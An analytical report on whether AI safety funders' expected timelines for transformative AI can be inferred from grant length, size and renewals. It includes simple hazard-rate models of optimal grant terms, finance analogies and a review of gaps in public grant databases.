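# Grant duration, size and renewal patterns as measures of AI safety funder time horizons

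## What does it mean to infer a funder's timeline from its grants?

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced AI systems reliable and under human control, and the policies and institutions this would require. Government agencies, foundations, companies and private donors fund much of it through grants. Many of these funders are preparing for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, but they disagree about when it will arrive. A timeline is a person's or organisation's probability distribution over that date. People often summarise it by its median, the year by which they think transformative AI is as likely as not to have arrived.

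A funder's timeline should affect what it pays for. A ten-year research programme has little appeal for someone who expects transformative AI in three. Few funders publish a date, but one could try to infer it from the length and size of their grants, how often they renew them, and what share goes to universities for several years at a time. These patterns may not reveal what the funder believes.

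The Long-Term Future Fund, a small grantmaker, gave the researcher Logan Smith $40,000 for six months to build language-model tools for alignment research, according to the fund's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024 (Zhang, Parikh et al.). The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, by contrast, appoints biomedical scientists as Investigators for seven-year terms, which it will renew indefinitely if each review goes well. UMass Amherst (2024) puts the value at roughly $11 million per scientist per term.

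The lengths of these grants are weak evidence that the small fund expects the world to change soon or that the medical institute does not. Smith's stipend was one of a series, as the fund had been paying $40,000 every six months for two years. HHMI supports biology and medicine, not AI safety, and it offers seven years so that established scientists can pursue bold ideas, not because of a forecast about AI.

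### The measures

The grant term is the period a funder commits to at the start of a single award. It was six months for Smith and is seven years for an HHMI Investigator. Dividing the amount by the term in years gives the annualised size, which is $80,000 for Smith and about $1.6 million for the Investigator. HHMI's award is 275 times as large as Smith's in total, but only about 20 times as large per year.

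A multi-year award is one with a committed term of two years or more. Smith's stipends added up to two years of support, but none was a multi-year award because the fund committed to only six months at a time. The grant term doesn't show this repeated support, but the renewal rate captures some of it. The renewal rate is the share of ending grants that the same funder follows with another grant for the same work or organisation.

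A funder's implicit timeline is the timeline that would best explain its grants, whether or not the funder states it. By this definition, every funder has one, even those with no view on AI timelines. HHMI, for example, has a long implicit timeline, although AI probably played no part in its choice of seven years.

### Why not ask the funders?

Funders describe their timelines only vaguely. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. The head of its AI safety grantmaking writes in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) that many experts now think transformative AI may come sooner than they had expected, "potentially within the next few years". The same person reports having shortened their own timeline but gives no median, and adds that most of the work is worth doing even if timelines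 are long. *Navigating Transformative AI*, the fund's standing description, describes a "strong possibility" that AI systems will soon outperform humans in nearly all cognitive domains, but gives no timeframe.

Even a clear statement of a funder's timeline might be a poor guide to its grants. The September post also announces a $68 million renewal over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for the safety laboratory Redwood Research. If transformative AI does come within a few years, it could arrive before the Epoch grant ends. This is consistent with a short timeline, because an organisation can be useful until transformative AI arrives and perhaps afterwards. But someone who saw only the grant terms would not guess how urgent the post's text is.

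A measure based on what funders do is useful because their public statements don't settle some practical questions. A researcher deciding whether to leave a secure job for grant-funded work wants to know if the funder will still care about the project in four years. A donor trying to fill gaps wants to know which kinds of slow work other funders have given up on.

### From behaviour to belief

Economists have made the same kind of inference from financial markets. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that short timelines should push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Investors have less reason to save if they expect AI either to kill them or to make everyone so much richer that money will matter less to them, so borrowers must offer higher rates. Since real rates over 30- to 50-year horizons were low, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that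 period or markets were badly underestimating it, but they could not tell which from investors' behaviour alone.

A textbook version of the relation shows where the trouble lies:

r ≈ ρ + p + γg − ½γ²σ²

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is investors' plain impatience, and p is the yearly probability of an outcome after which money is worthless. Expected growth in consumption is g, uncertainty about that growth is σ, and γ measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. An observer sees only r and wants to infer p or g from it. But ρ and p are added together, so r alone can't show whether investors are more impatient or more worried about such an outcome.

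Later evidence conflicts with the simple argument that faster AI progress should raise bond yields. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 release dates for major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines clustered around releases after which forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

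In Andrews and Farboodi's basic model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.098 percentage points. With γ set at two, either change lowers r by the same amount. In other models they discuss, yields can fall while growth expectations rise, for instance because AI gains go to wealthy households that save a lot and want safe assets. They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but leave open what investors believe about it.

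Timelines are harder to infer from grants than from bond prices. Andrews and Farboodi could compare prices in one of the world's most liquid markets shortly before and after a known date, which removed the effect of anything that stayed constant. A funder makes a few dozen awards a year, on its own schedule, and each one reflects a negotiation with a particular applicant.

The inference from grants also works only if the funder's belief shapes the terms of its awards and somebody records those terms.

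The first condition fails whenever something else fixes the terms. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org ran a joint call on safety in systems of many AI agents. The call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, offers every project one to two years, whatever its budget. A foundation, a technology company and a government agency may well have different timelines, but inferring their timelines from these grants would assign them all the same one.

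The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants mainly on behalf of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists an amount and a purpose for each recipient but no grant term, so these grants can't be compared with others by term or annualised size. Records can also mislead. The donor page of the research group Epoch AI, *Support Us*, lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving for October 2026. That is almost exactly a third of the $68 million that Coefficient announced over three years, so it is probably the first annual payment. Someone working from Epoch's list alone would think the award was a third of its true size, and might later count two further payments as renewals although the funder had made only one decision.

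### Three meanings of "time horizon"

People who say a funder has a short time horizon may mean any of three things, and a short grant is compatible with all of them.

**Expectation**, the timeline in the strict sense, is when the funder thinks transformative AI will arrive. It can vary within an organisation. In 2025, Coefficient Giving set up a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Its other AI teams divide their work by theme and hedge across different dates. A single timeline inferred for Coefficient as a whole would blend the two approaches and might not match the view of anyone who works there.

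**Patience** is how much weight a funder gives to results that come late. Suppose one funder sees a 20% chance each year that transformative AI will make a project pointless, but otherwise does not mind waiting. Another doesn't consider AI at all, but values a result 20% less for every year of delay. Both value a result three years away at about half its value today (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Their grants could look identical, so grants alone may not show whether a funder expects transformative AI soon or is simply impatient.

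A funder may also hurry because it expects other donors to give more later. Besides timelines, Coefficient's post gives a second reason for speed. A large amount of new philanthropic money may be coming, and organisations need time to grow, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. EA Funds, which closed the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026 and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, makes much the same case for spending early. It cites Coefficient's decision to raise its 2026 support for the recommendations of the charity evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, which Coefficient explained by expected growth in future giving. GiveWell works mainly on global health, where the date of transformative AI is not the usual reason for spending quickly.

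**Commitment** is how far ahead the funder can promise money. The Long-Term Future Fund relied largely on donations. Zhang and colleagues recount that it raised its bar for grants several times in response to liquidity problems, with a peak around September 2023, and Zhang hoped to find larger and steadier donors to give it a longer runway. A fund in that position would struggle to promise anyone three years of funding, whatever its managers thought about AI timelines.

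Public funding can also limit how long projects run. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) recommends four to six months for projects that the institute pays for directly, and six to 24 months for projects in the same programme generally. The research agenda is the same for both, so the shorter figure probably reflects the institute's budget more than its forecasts.

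A long commitment also doesn't guarantee long grants. The German investor Jan Beckers has pledged €50 million over three to seven years to the new GTR AI Safety Fund, whose grants may cover anything from initial research or computing costs to several years of building an organisation.

The fund's cash position explains the six-month length of Smith's stipend at least as well as its managers' timelines do. Smith also received repeated payments over two years, which is evidence against treating six months as the fund's time horizon.

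### Who the funders are

The funders fall roughly into public agencies, science philanthropies and effective-altruist funders. The last group grew out of, or has close ties to, the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money where it does the most good.

Public agencies mostly announce programmes, not yearly totals for AI safety:

- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI. According to UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round of that programme, launched in 2025, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, and a similar round in 2026 is unlikely. The money is only partly public. Companies and philanthropies belong to the coalition behind it, and UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's share at £5.6 million.
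- ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, as reported in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. It announced that sum in 2024 for the programme as a whole.
- In the United States the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run a joint programme on interpretability, control and robustness, which DARPA's *AI Forge* describes. Its current cycle offers universities about $1.5 million each for one year.

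Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects yearly figures, many of them estimates, for the philanthropic funders. The table uses the bulletin's figures as of 1 November 2026, except for Coefficient's, which come from Coefficient itself. Schmidt Sciences is the only science philanthropy in the table. HHMI is also a science philanthropy, but it serves only as a comparison.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026, expected |
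|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker financed mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $351m | over $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60m | $200m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35m | $64m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit working on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems | $30m | up to $100m |
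| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with a focus on Asia and Europe | no figure | $100m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15m | $40m |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds, new in 2026 | none | $45m |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that makes small, fast grants | almost none | $11m |
| Manifund | Open platform for funding projects | $6m | $8m |
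| Long-Term Future Fund, now Transformative AI Fund | Small grants for early-stage work | $1.2m | $4m |

The rows overlap because some of these funders give to or through one another. They also include some money for causes other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* finds that 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 money went to AI. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, fits none of the groups. Manifund expects it to give about $250 million in 2026, but by the start of November it had not published a list of its grants for AI resilience, the programme that includes model safety.

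Coefficient accounts for roughly 70% of Manifund's 2025 total and more than half of its 2026 total, so an average grant term for the whole field, weighted by money, would mostly describe Coefficient. If every grant counted equally, BlueDot would dominate instead. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth about $9 million in total, nearly all within the year, while Coefficient's two main public lists showed 88 grants for 2026. Any comparison of time horizons therefore has to examine each funder separately.

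## How closely should grant length follow a funder's timeline in theory?

A funder that expects transformative AI soon has a reason to avoid long grants, but the strength of that reason depends on what the grants pay for. A small model, made for this report and not taken from any funder, can illustrate how.

Suppose transformative AI arrives at a constant rate h per year. However long the world has already waited, the chance for the coming year stays the same. The probability that transformative AI has not arrived after t years is then e^(-ht), and the median M is the time at which this probability falls to one half:

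M = ln 2 / h ≈ 0.69 / h

A funder with a median of 10 years has an h of about 0.07, or roughly a 7% chance each year. With a median of three years, h is 0.23, or a 21% chance each year. The probability that transformative AI has not yet arrived halves every M years, so it also equals 2^(-t/M).

Some forecasts put advanced AI about 3 years away, and others about 30. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and a median date of 2050 if so. This implies an overall median of about 2057, roughly 30 years away. One forecaster in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a 60% chance of an "Automated Coder" by January 2030, if developers go as fast as they technically can. With an Automated Coder, the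 leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Neither milestone is quite the same as transformative AI, but grant terms would have to reveal a difference of about this size.

### Work that is useful as it is done

Some work helps straight away. A group that tracks AI progress or advises a government is useful in its first year and does not have to finish anything. Assume that each month of such work has the same value until transformative AI arrives and none afterwards. The expected useful share of a T-year grant is the average of e^(-ht) over the term:

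(1 − e^(-hT)) / (hT)

| Funder's median | One-year grant | Three-year grant | Five-year grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| 10 years | 97% | 90% | 85% |
| 5 years | 93% | 82% | 72% |
| 3 years | 89% | 72% | 59% |

The share falls slowly as the median gets shorter. A funder with a three-year median sees a 50% chance that transformative AI will arrive before a three-year grant ends, yet still expects 72% of the money to do some good, because all the work done before the arrival counts.

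Grant length is therefore a weak signal of a funder's timeline. At a 10-year median, a dollar in a one-year grant is 97% useful and a dollar in a three-year grant is 90% useful, so the longer grant is worth choosing if it makes the work more than 7% more valuable. A research group might achieve that just by offering three-year contracts, which help it hire better people. The threshold is only 2% at a 30-year median, and 24% at a three-year median. If a funder with a three-year median cares a lot about stable staffing and a funder with a 30-year median hardly considers it, both could make the same three-year grants.

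The table also assumes that the funder loses the whole grant if transformative AI arrives early. Coefficient Giving seems to pay its three-year grant to Epoch AI in yearly parts. If a funder that pays this way can keep or redirect the later payments, an early arrival wastes at most one year's money. At a 10-year median, the useful share of what it spends on a three-year grant rises from 90% to 97%. A funder with a short timeline then has little reason to avoid long grants.

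### Work that someone must finish and use

Other work is worthless until it is complete and somebody applies it. A new method for checking whether an AI system is deceptive helps only if the researchers finish it and a developer adopts it in time. Call the delay between the end of the project and its use the lag, L. The chance that the work is in time is

e^(-h(T+L))

A five-year project with a five-year lag has a 79% chance of being in time if the median is 30 years, 50% if it is 10 years, and 10% if it is three. Funders with different timelines should disagree sharply about such a project but would nearly agree about a three-year grant to a group that tracks AI progress.

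A year of lag does as much damage as a year of term, but lags vary far more. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) examined 222,041 grants to large US research universities from 2000 to 2012 and found that terms above six years were exceptionally rare. The lag can be close to zero for a software tool and several decades for a theory. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, traces deep learning, the basis of current AI, to ideas from the 1970s and 1980s that needed this century's data and computing power. With a 30-year lag, even a funder whose median timeline is 30 years would give a project less than an even chance of being useful in time.

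| Project | Median 30 years | Median 10 years | Median 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years, no lag | 95% | 87% | 63% |
| Five years, no lag | 89% | 71% | 31% |
| Two years, ten-year lag | 76% | 44% | 6% |

A two-year grant for theory that nobody could use for a decade is better evidence of a long timeline than a five-year grant for a tool that people could use immediately. But funders record how long a grant lasts, not the lag before its results can be used. An observer has to guess the lag from the topic, and even the funder could only guess. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024), a review of the economics of grants, points out that neither funders nor researchers can know in advance whether years of research will lead to a significant discovery, or whether it will matter outside science. Only the funder's own guess at the time of the award would help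 reveal its timeline, and the funder may never have made one.

### Can fundamental research still pay off in time?

On these figures, a funder with a short timeline should stop paying for slow research. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which offered about $40 million, contains an argument against stopping. Part of the call sought safety techniques that would still work on AI far more capable than people. Open Philanthropy thought this would need fundamental research, and acknowledged that such research often takes years or decades to yield anything usable.

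It gave several reasons why the work might still be in time, including that AI systems might take many years to become dangerously superhuman and that society might deliberately slow their development. In the model, either would push back the deadline. If the deadline is five years after transformative AI arrives, the chance that a two-year project with a ten-year lag is in time rises from 6% to 20% for a funder with a three-year median.

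If AI progress stays fast, researchers could instead shorten the lag by using AI assistants to automate much of the remaining work. Cutting the lag from ten years to two, without changing the deadline, raises the same funder's chance from 6% to 40%. Open Philanthropy added that research done now could make the early assistants more reliable and let the automation start sooner.

The argument about assistants looks stronger now than it did in early 2025. 80,000 Hours notes that AI solved hundreds of important mathematical problems in October 2026, many of which had been open for decades. Safety research that consists of proving theorems could speed up in the same way, but much safety research is not of this kind. Somebody has to decide whether a theory describes real AI systems and covers the dangers that matter. AI has improved less in areas where answers are hard to check, and an unreliable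 assistant would also be bad at judging whether assistants are reliable.

Even if the argument is right, it shows only that slow research has some value on a short timeline. To win funding, slow research has to be worth more than faster work. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Its favourite topics were mostly experiments on current models, but they included a more theoretical one, estimating how often a model will misbehave in very rare situations.

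The call also shows that the grant term has little to do with the lag. It invited research that might take decades to prove useful, but single projects would typically last six months to two years.

### When longer projects are worth more

In the model so far, only the staffing advantage favours a long project over a short one. But some projects need time because the researchers must build equipment, learn a new field or wait for results. Suppose a finished project of length T is worth T^a and its cost is proportional to T. Doubling the project's length then multiplies its value by 2 if a is 1, by 2.1 if a is 1.1, and by 2.8 if a is 1.5.

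The expected value per dollar is then proportional to

T^(a−1) × e^(-h(T+L))

Making the project longer raises the T^(a−1) part and lowers the chance that the work is in time. The best term is the one at which the two effects balance, where (a−1)/T = h. In terms of the median,

T* = (a−1) M / ln 2

This holds when *a* is above 1. If *a* is 1 or less, the shortest possible project is best. A funder with a 10-year median timeline should choose 7.2-year projects if *a* is 1.5, and 1.4-year projects if *a* is 1.1.

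The lag does not appear in the formula. With a constant rate of arrival, a ten-year lag reduces the value of short and long projects by the same proportion, so it does not change which length is best. A funder that backs slow theory would choose the same term as one that backs immediately useful tools if they had the same median and the same a. The lag does strongly affect whether a project is worth funding.

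To infer a funder's timeline from its grant length, an observer has to rearrange the formula as M = T* ln 2 / (a−1). A two-year term implies a median of 2.8 years if a is 1.5, 13.9 years if a is 1.1, and nearly 28 years if a is 1.05. The observer therefore can't recover the timeline without knowing a, and nobody knows a for AI safety research to the nearest tenth. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that several combinations of causes would produce the same observation and can't be told apart from it alone.

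Some evidence about a comes from elsewhere in science. Myers and Tham asked US professors how they would change their research if they received a hypothetical grant of a randomly chosen size and length. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks and made researchers in general less concerned with speed, but the effects were small. Changing a grant's design by 15% to 30% changed the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. If extra time changes so little about how researchers work, a may not be far above 1, where the formula is most sensitive to small errors. The survey also measured what professors said they would do, not the value of the results.

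The same survey asked professors which grants they would prefer. On average they would give up only about $50,000 to have a grant last another year, and they valued 1% more money nearly four times as much as 1% more time. These answers can't be used to estimate *a* either, because Myers and Tham assumed that a grant with twice the money and twice the time is worth exactly twice as much to the professor, which sets *a* to 1.

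The formula gives absurd answers for ordinary science grants. The median grant at the universities that Myers and Tham studied is three years long. With a at 1.5, this implies that university funders in 2000–2012 had a median timeline of 4.2 years to transformative AI. Three years is a normal length for a research grant for reasons unconnected with AI, so an AI safety funder that follows the custom will seem to have a short timeline.

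The funder's impatience is another unknown. If it discounts later results at a yearly rate δ, the best term becomes (a−1)/(h+δ). Forestry economists reached the same result for the best age to fell trees that might burn down. If a is 1.5 and the funder makes two-year grants, h and δ must add up to 0.25. The funder's median timeline is then 2.8 years if it does not discount, 4.6 years if δ is 0.1, and 13.9 years if δ is 0.2.

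Chow and colleagues tried to infer investors' timelines from interest rates, but these also depend on other unknowns. In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), interest rates before transformative AI depend both on when households expect it to arrive and on how much their wealth will determine their share of AI labour once it does.

Comparing funders is safer than inferring a date from one funder's grants. If two funders pay for the same kind of project and neither discounts, a is the same for both and cancels out, so a funder that chooses four-year projects has twice the median of one that chooses two-year projects. The same comparison works for one funder at two dates if it has not changed what it funds or how patient it is.

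### Forecasts without a constant yearly chance

A constant rate fits some forecasts much better than others. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. After allowing for the 20% chance that it does not, the implied rate stays between about 1.7% and 2.7% a year for the rest of the century.

The forecaster in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* who gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 gives 80% by January 2035. If the yearly chance of one arriving, given that none had yet, stayed the same after 2030, the 2035 figure would be 90%. The forecast instead implies that this yearly chance roughly halves after 2030. 80,000 Hours gives a reason to expect a drop like this. Spending on computing power and research cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, so either AGI arrives by about then or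 progress slows.

In Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, the yearly chance of AGI falls for a different reason. Each year without AGI is evidence that AGI is hard to build, which lowers the chance for the next year. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors* explains the method by counting failed yearly attempts from 1956, when researchers first seriously tried to build AGI, which gives 65 by 2021.

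A falling rate makes long projects look better than the simple model suggests. If the Automated Coder is the deadline, a project that delivers in January 2030 has a 40% chance of being in time, and one that delivers five years later has a 20% chance. With a constant rate, the later project's chance would be only 10%. A funder with a very short median could therefore reasonably keep some slow projects in case AI takes longer than expected.

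Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. A funder that gives equal weight to medians of 3 and 30 years puts the chance that transformative AI has not arrived at 72% after three years and 45% after ten. A funder with a constant rate and the same 72% chance at three years would put it at 33% after ten. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* credits the general result to Sozou. A known, constant risk of losing a reward makes its value fall exponentially with delay, whereas an unknown risk makes it fall roughly hyperbolically, which is slower at long delays.

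Forecasts also change before grants end. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. A three-year grant made before such a change would continue long after the funder's view had changed, so its length reflects, at best, what the funder believed when it signed the grant.

### How finance infers investors' horizons

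Finance researchers have long tried to infer horizons from behaviour, with much better data. Gaspar, Massa and Matos (2005), in *Shareholder investment horizons and the market for corporate control*, wanted to know whether companies with short-term shareholders fare worse in takeovers. Investors' horizons are hard to observe, so they estimated them from the quarterly holdings that large US institutions must report. For each institution they calculated a churn rate, which amounts to

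Σ |Nₜ − Nₜ₋₁| Pₜ ÷ Σ ½(NₜPₜ + Nₜ₋₁Pₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of shares held in a company, P is the share price, t is the quarter, and the sums run over the companies in the portfolio. The numerator is the value of the shares the institution bought and sold during the quarter, and the denominator is the average value of its portfolio. Replacing one stock with another counts as both a sale and a purchase, so a churn rate of 39%, the median for the shareholders of bidding companies, means the institution replaced almost 20% of its portfolio in a quarter. That is about 80% in a year, which gives an average holding period of 12 / 0.8 = 15 months.

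The calculation needs no counterpart to *a* because it measures only behaviour. Gaspar and colleagues list many reasons why an institution might trade often. For example, mutual funds sell when their customers withdraw money, and fund managers may chase quick gains to prove their ability. These reasons need not involve beliefs about the future. The cause of the trading did not matter for their purpose, because any shareholder who will soon sell has little reason to supervise a company's managers. It may be what matters most to someone studying AI funders.

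The method assumes that turnover is not a proxy for some other trait of the investor. Gaspar and colleagues therefore used their sample of 3,814 takeover bids to control for investors' appetite for risk, portfolio concentration and level of investment in the industry concerned, and for whether they were activists or specialists in betting on mergers. A few dozen awards per funder are too few to separate so many influences on AI safety grants.

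Even with good data, estimates of time horizons depend on the measure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *New Data Shed Light on Mutual Fund Time Horizons* (2018) compares four measures of how long mutual funds hold stocks. Three of them gave an average of 15 to 17 months, but the churn rate gave 10 to 12. *Holding Horizon* avoids turnover and measures how long each fund has held each of its current stocks. The equivalent for grants would be to count how many years a funder has supported each grantee, whatever the length of the individual awards.

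Averages can hide important differences within a portfolio. Froot, Perold and Stein, in *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, imagine a company in which 10% of the shares change hands five times a year and the owners of the other 90% never sell. Average turnover is 50% a year, which suggests a two-year horizon that none of the shareholders has. An average grant length of three years is just as misleading for a funder that makes half its grants for one year and half for five.

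Froot and colleagues also distinguish how long investors hold a stock from the period over which someone judges their performance. A manager who plans to keep a stock for two years but faces a review every quarter may care mostly about the next quarter. Investors can also misjudge how much they trade. In a study by the consultancy Mercer, carried by CSRwire, nearly two-thirds of investment strategies traded more between 2006 and 2009 than their managers had expected, by 26% on average.

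Despite all this, the churn rate is convincing because it predicted a separate outcome, takeover premiums. Gaspar and colleagues found that companies whose shareholders held stocks for about 11 months instead of 15 received premiums that were 3% lower. Implicit timelines need a similar test. If grant terms reflect beliefs about AI, funders that make short grants should also avoid research with long lags, even when the individual projects would be short.

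## What do public grant records contain, and what do they leave out?

A researcher needs at least the amount, purpose and committed term of each grant to run such a test. Most AI safety funders that publish their grants give the amount and purpose, but the term is often missing, and the largest funder's database has no field for it.

### Coefficient Giving

A typical record is Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*, the web page for a grant to the research centre LISA. It has four fields: focus area, organisation, amount ($1,647,005) and award date (March 2025). A short description adds the sum in pounds, what LISA does and the date of the previous grant. The page doesn't say how long the grant lasts, so readers can't use it to calculate the amount per year.

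Many grant descriptions state how long the grant lasts, but Open Philanthropy's searchable table of grants lists only title, organisation, focus area, amount and date. Some of these fields are blank, including the amount for a University of Texas project on AI safety and computational complexity.

Funders can publish how long their grants last. The *Grants Database* of the Surdna Foundation, an American funder, lists grant terms in months. Surdna gave one group $150,000 for 36 months and another $50,000 for 12 months. Both grants come to $50,000 a year, but in Open Philanthropy's table, which doesn't list terms, the first would look three times as large.

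The descriptions have also become rarer. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the funder wrote a summary page for most grants from 2012 through mid-2025. For later grants, the public mostly has only the database entry and any announcement by the funder or grantee. The three-year term for Epoch AI and the two-year term for Redwood Research come from one such announcement. Funders tend to announce their biggest grants, so these terms are a poor sample of the rest. The most recent years therefore have the fewest published terms, which makes it harder to tell whether Coefficient's grants became shorter as its staff's timelines did.

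In late 2024 an analyst spent a few hours classifying the AI grants in Open Philanthropy's database by hand. The analyst counted $28 million for technical AI safety that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do. Excluding those, funding had fallen by about 80% since 2022. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that the website did not yet include every grant approved in 2024, so that year's total was too low to compare with earlier ones.

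The analyst classified most grants from their titles alone. This works reasonably well for topics, because a title usually names the research, but it can't work for durations, which appear in neither the titles nor the table's columns. To study durations, the analyst would have had to read every description, and many of those don't give one either.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund

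The Survival and Flourishing Fund's tables list the donor, the organisation, the amount, the purpose (nearly always general support) and the charity that receives the money. Many small projects are not legal entities, so a charity receives the money for them. In one round, Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, received money on behalf of three other groups, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Matching grants by receiving charity would attribute all this money to one organisation, and might make Apollo's later grants, under its own name, look like grants to a newcomer.

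Long-Term Future Fund reports are more informative but inconsistent. In the 2023–24 report by Zhang and colleagues, the one-line purpose of a grant often includes its term, such as six months for Logan Smith. In EA Funds' *November 2020* (2020), none of the 11 one-line purposes includes a term. The fund managers' longer write-ups supply some of the missing terms: three years for Richard Ngo's PhD, and one year each of independent research for Lee Sharkey and Nuño Sempere. The write-up for Vanessa Kosoy, who received $100,000 to develop a mathematical theory of AI alignment, gives the fund's reasons for liking the work but not how long the money should last.

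Some of the 2020 amounts are upper limits. Ngo was to receive up to $150,000 and return part of it if other funders contributed, so the grant was worth at most $50,000 a year.

EA Funds later replaced the reports with a database. *EA Funds has a public grants database* explains that the reports had taken up too much of the fund managers' time, and says the database lists the fund, a project summary, the grantee and the amount. A grant's length is now public only if someone includes it in the summary. EA Funds' page for the successor fund, *Transformative AI Fund*, gives a typical grant size of $10,000 to $150,000 but no typical length.

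### Public agencies and shared databases

Public agencies are better than private funders at recording dates. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) run searchable award databases. Three other sources cover private funders: grant data published under the British 360Giving standard, the tax returns in which US private foundations must list their grants, and the Donations List Website, Vipul Naik's independent collection of donation records.

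| Source | Dates or term | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| NSF award search | Start date and estimated end date | NSF pays some awards in instalments, so the amount so far can be below the intended total |
| NIH RePORTER | Dates for the project and for each budget period | Each year of funding has its own record, so a five-year award can look like five awards |
| UKRI Gateway to Research | Start and end dates | A project that moves to another university can appear twice |
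| 360Giving | Optional planned dates and duration in months | Funders can leave the optional fields blank |
| Foundation tax returns | None | They list the year's payments, with promised later payments in a separate list |
| Donations List Website | An intended funding period for some entries | The rest depends on what the funder published |

NSF also publishes average durations and annualised sizes, but only for research grants, which made up about 8,700 of its 10,900 competitive awards in fiscal year 2022. These averages exclude fellowships, conferences and equipment, so a fair comparison with Coefficient would have to exclude Coefficient's prizes, workshops and training courses as well.

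Tax returns are hard to use to fill the gaps in Coefficient Giving's database, because its main company generally doesn't pay the grants. Coefficient Giving recommends them to a separate grantmaking entity or to outside partners, including the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Good Ventures Foundation. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust also make grants for many unrelated donors, and their returns don't show which donor recommended which grant.

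### How often does a description include a term?

Archived listing pages from Open Philanthropy's old website show the beginning of each grant description, so readers can count the terms included there. On page 27, six of the ten entries included a term, and all six were for two years. Five of the ten entries were related to AI, and three of those included a term.

Six more pages bring the total to 68 entries, not counting one duplicate. Most seem to date from 2024 and early 2025. Here, "AI-related" means work on AI safety, AI governance or measuring what AI systems can do. It excludes medical uses of AI and organisations that work on catastrophic risks in general.

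| Term in the description | AI-related entries | Other entries |
|---|---|---|
| About one year | 1 | 2 |
| Two years | 11 | 13 |
| Three years | 1 | 5 |
| Four or five years | 1 | 2 |
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 30 | 38 |

Just over half of all entries list a term, and slightly under half of the AI-related ones do. One page lists a term for seven of its nine entries, and another for only one of nine. Someone who read only page 27 might think every grant lasts two years, but other pages include a four-year AI governance programme at Oxford and a five-year trial of snakebite drugs.

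Of the 14 AI-related grants with a stated term, 13 (93%) are for two years or more, but this figure is almost useless by itself because it ignores the 16 grants with no stated term. Three of those 16 were certainly short, as they funded hackathon prizes, a bootcamp of several weeks and projects for a single winter cohort of the research training programme MATS. Across all 30 grants, the share lasting two years or more would be 43% if none of the other 13 lasted that long and 87% if all of them did. For awards of three years or more, the same calculation gives a range of 7% to 50%.

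The terms that do appear suggest that the missing ones are likely to be short. Only three of the 36 are below two years, and each is a special case. Two are for "exit grants", with which the funder ends its support, and the third is for a one-year pilot. It would be strange if Open Philanthropy made almost no ordinary one-year grants, so the people writing the descriptions probably tended to mention a term only when it was longer than a year.

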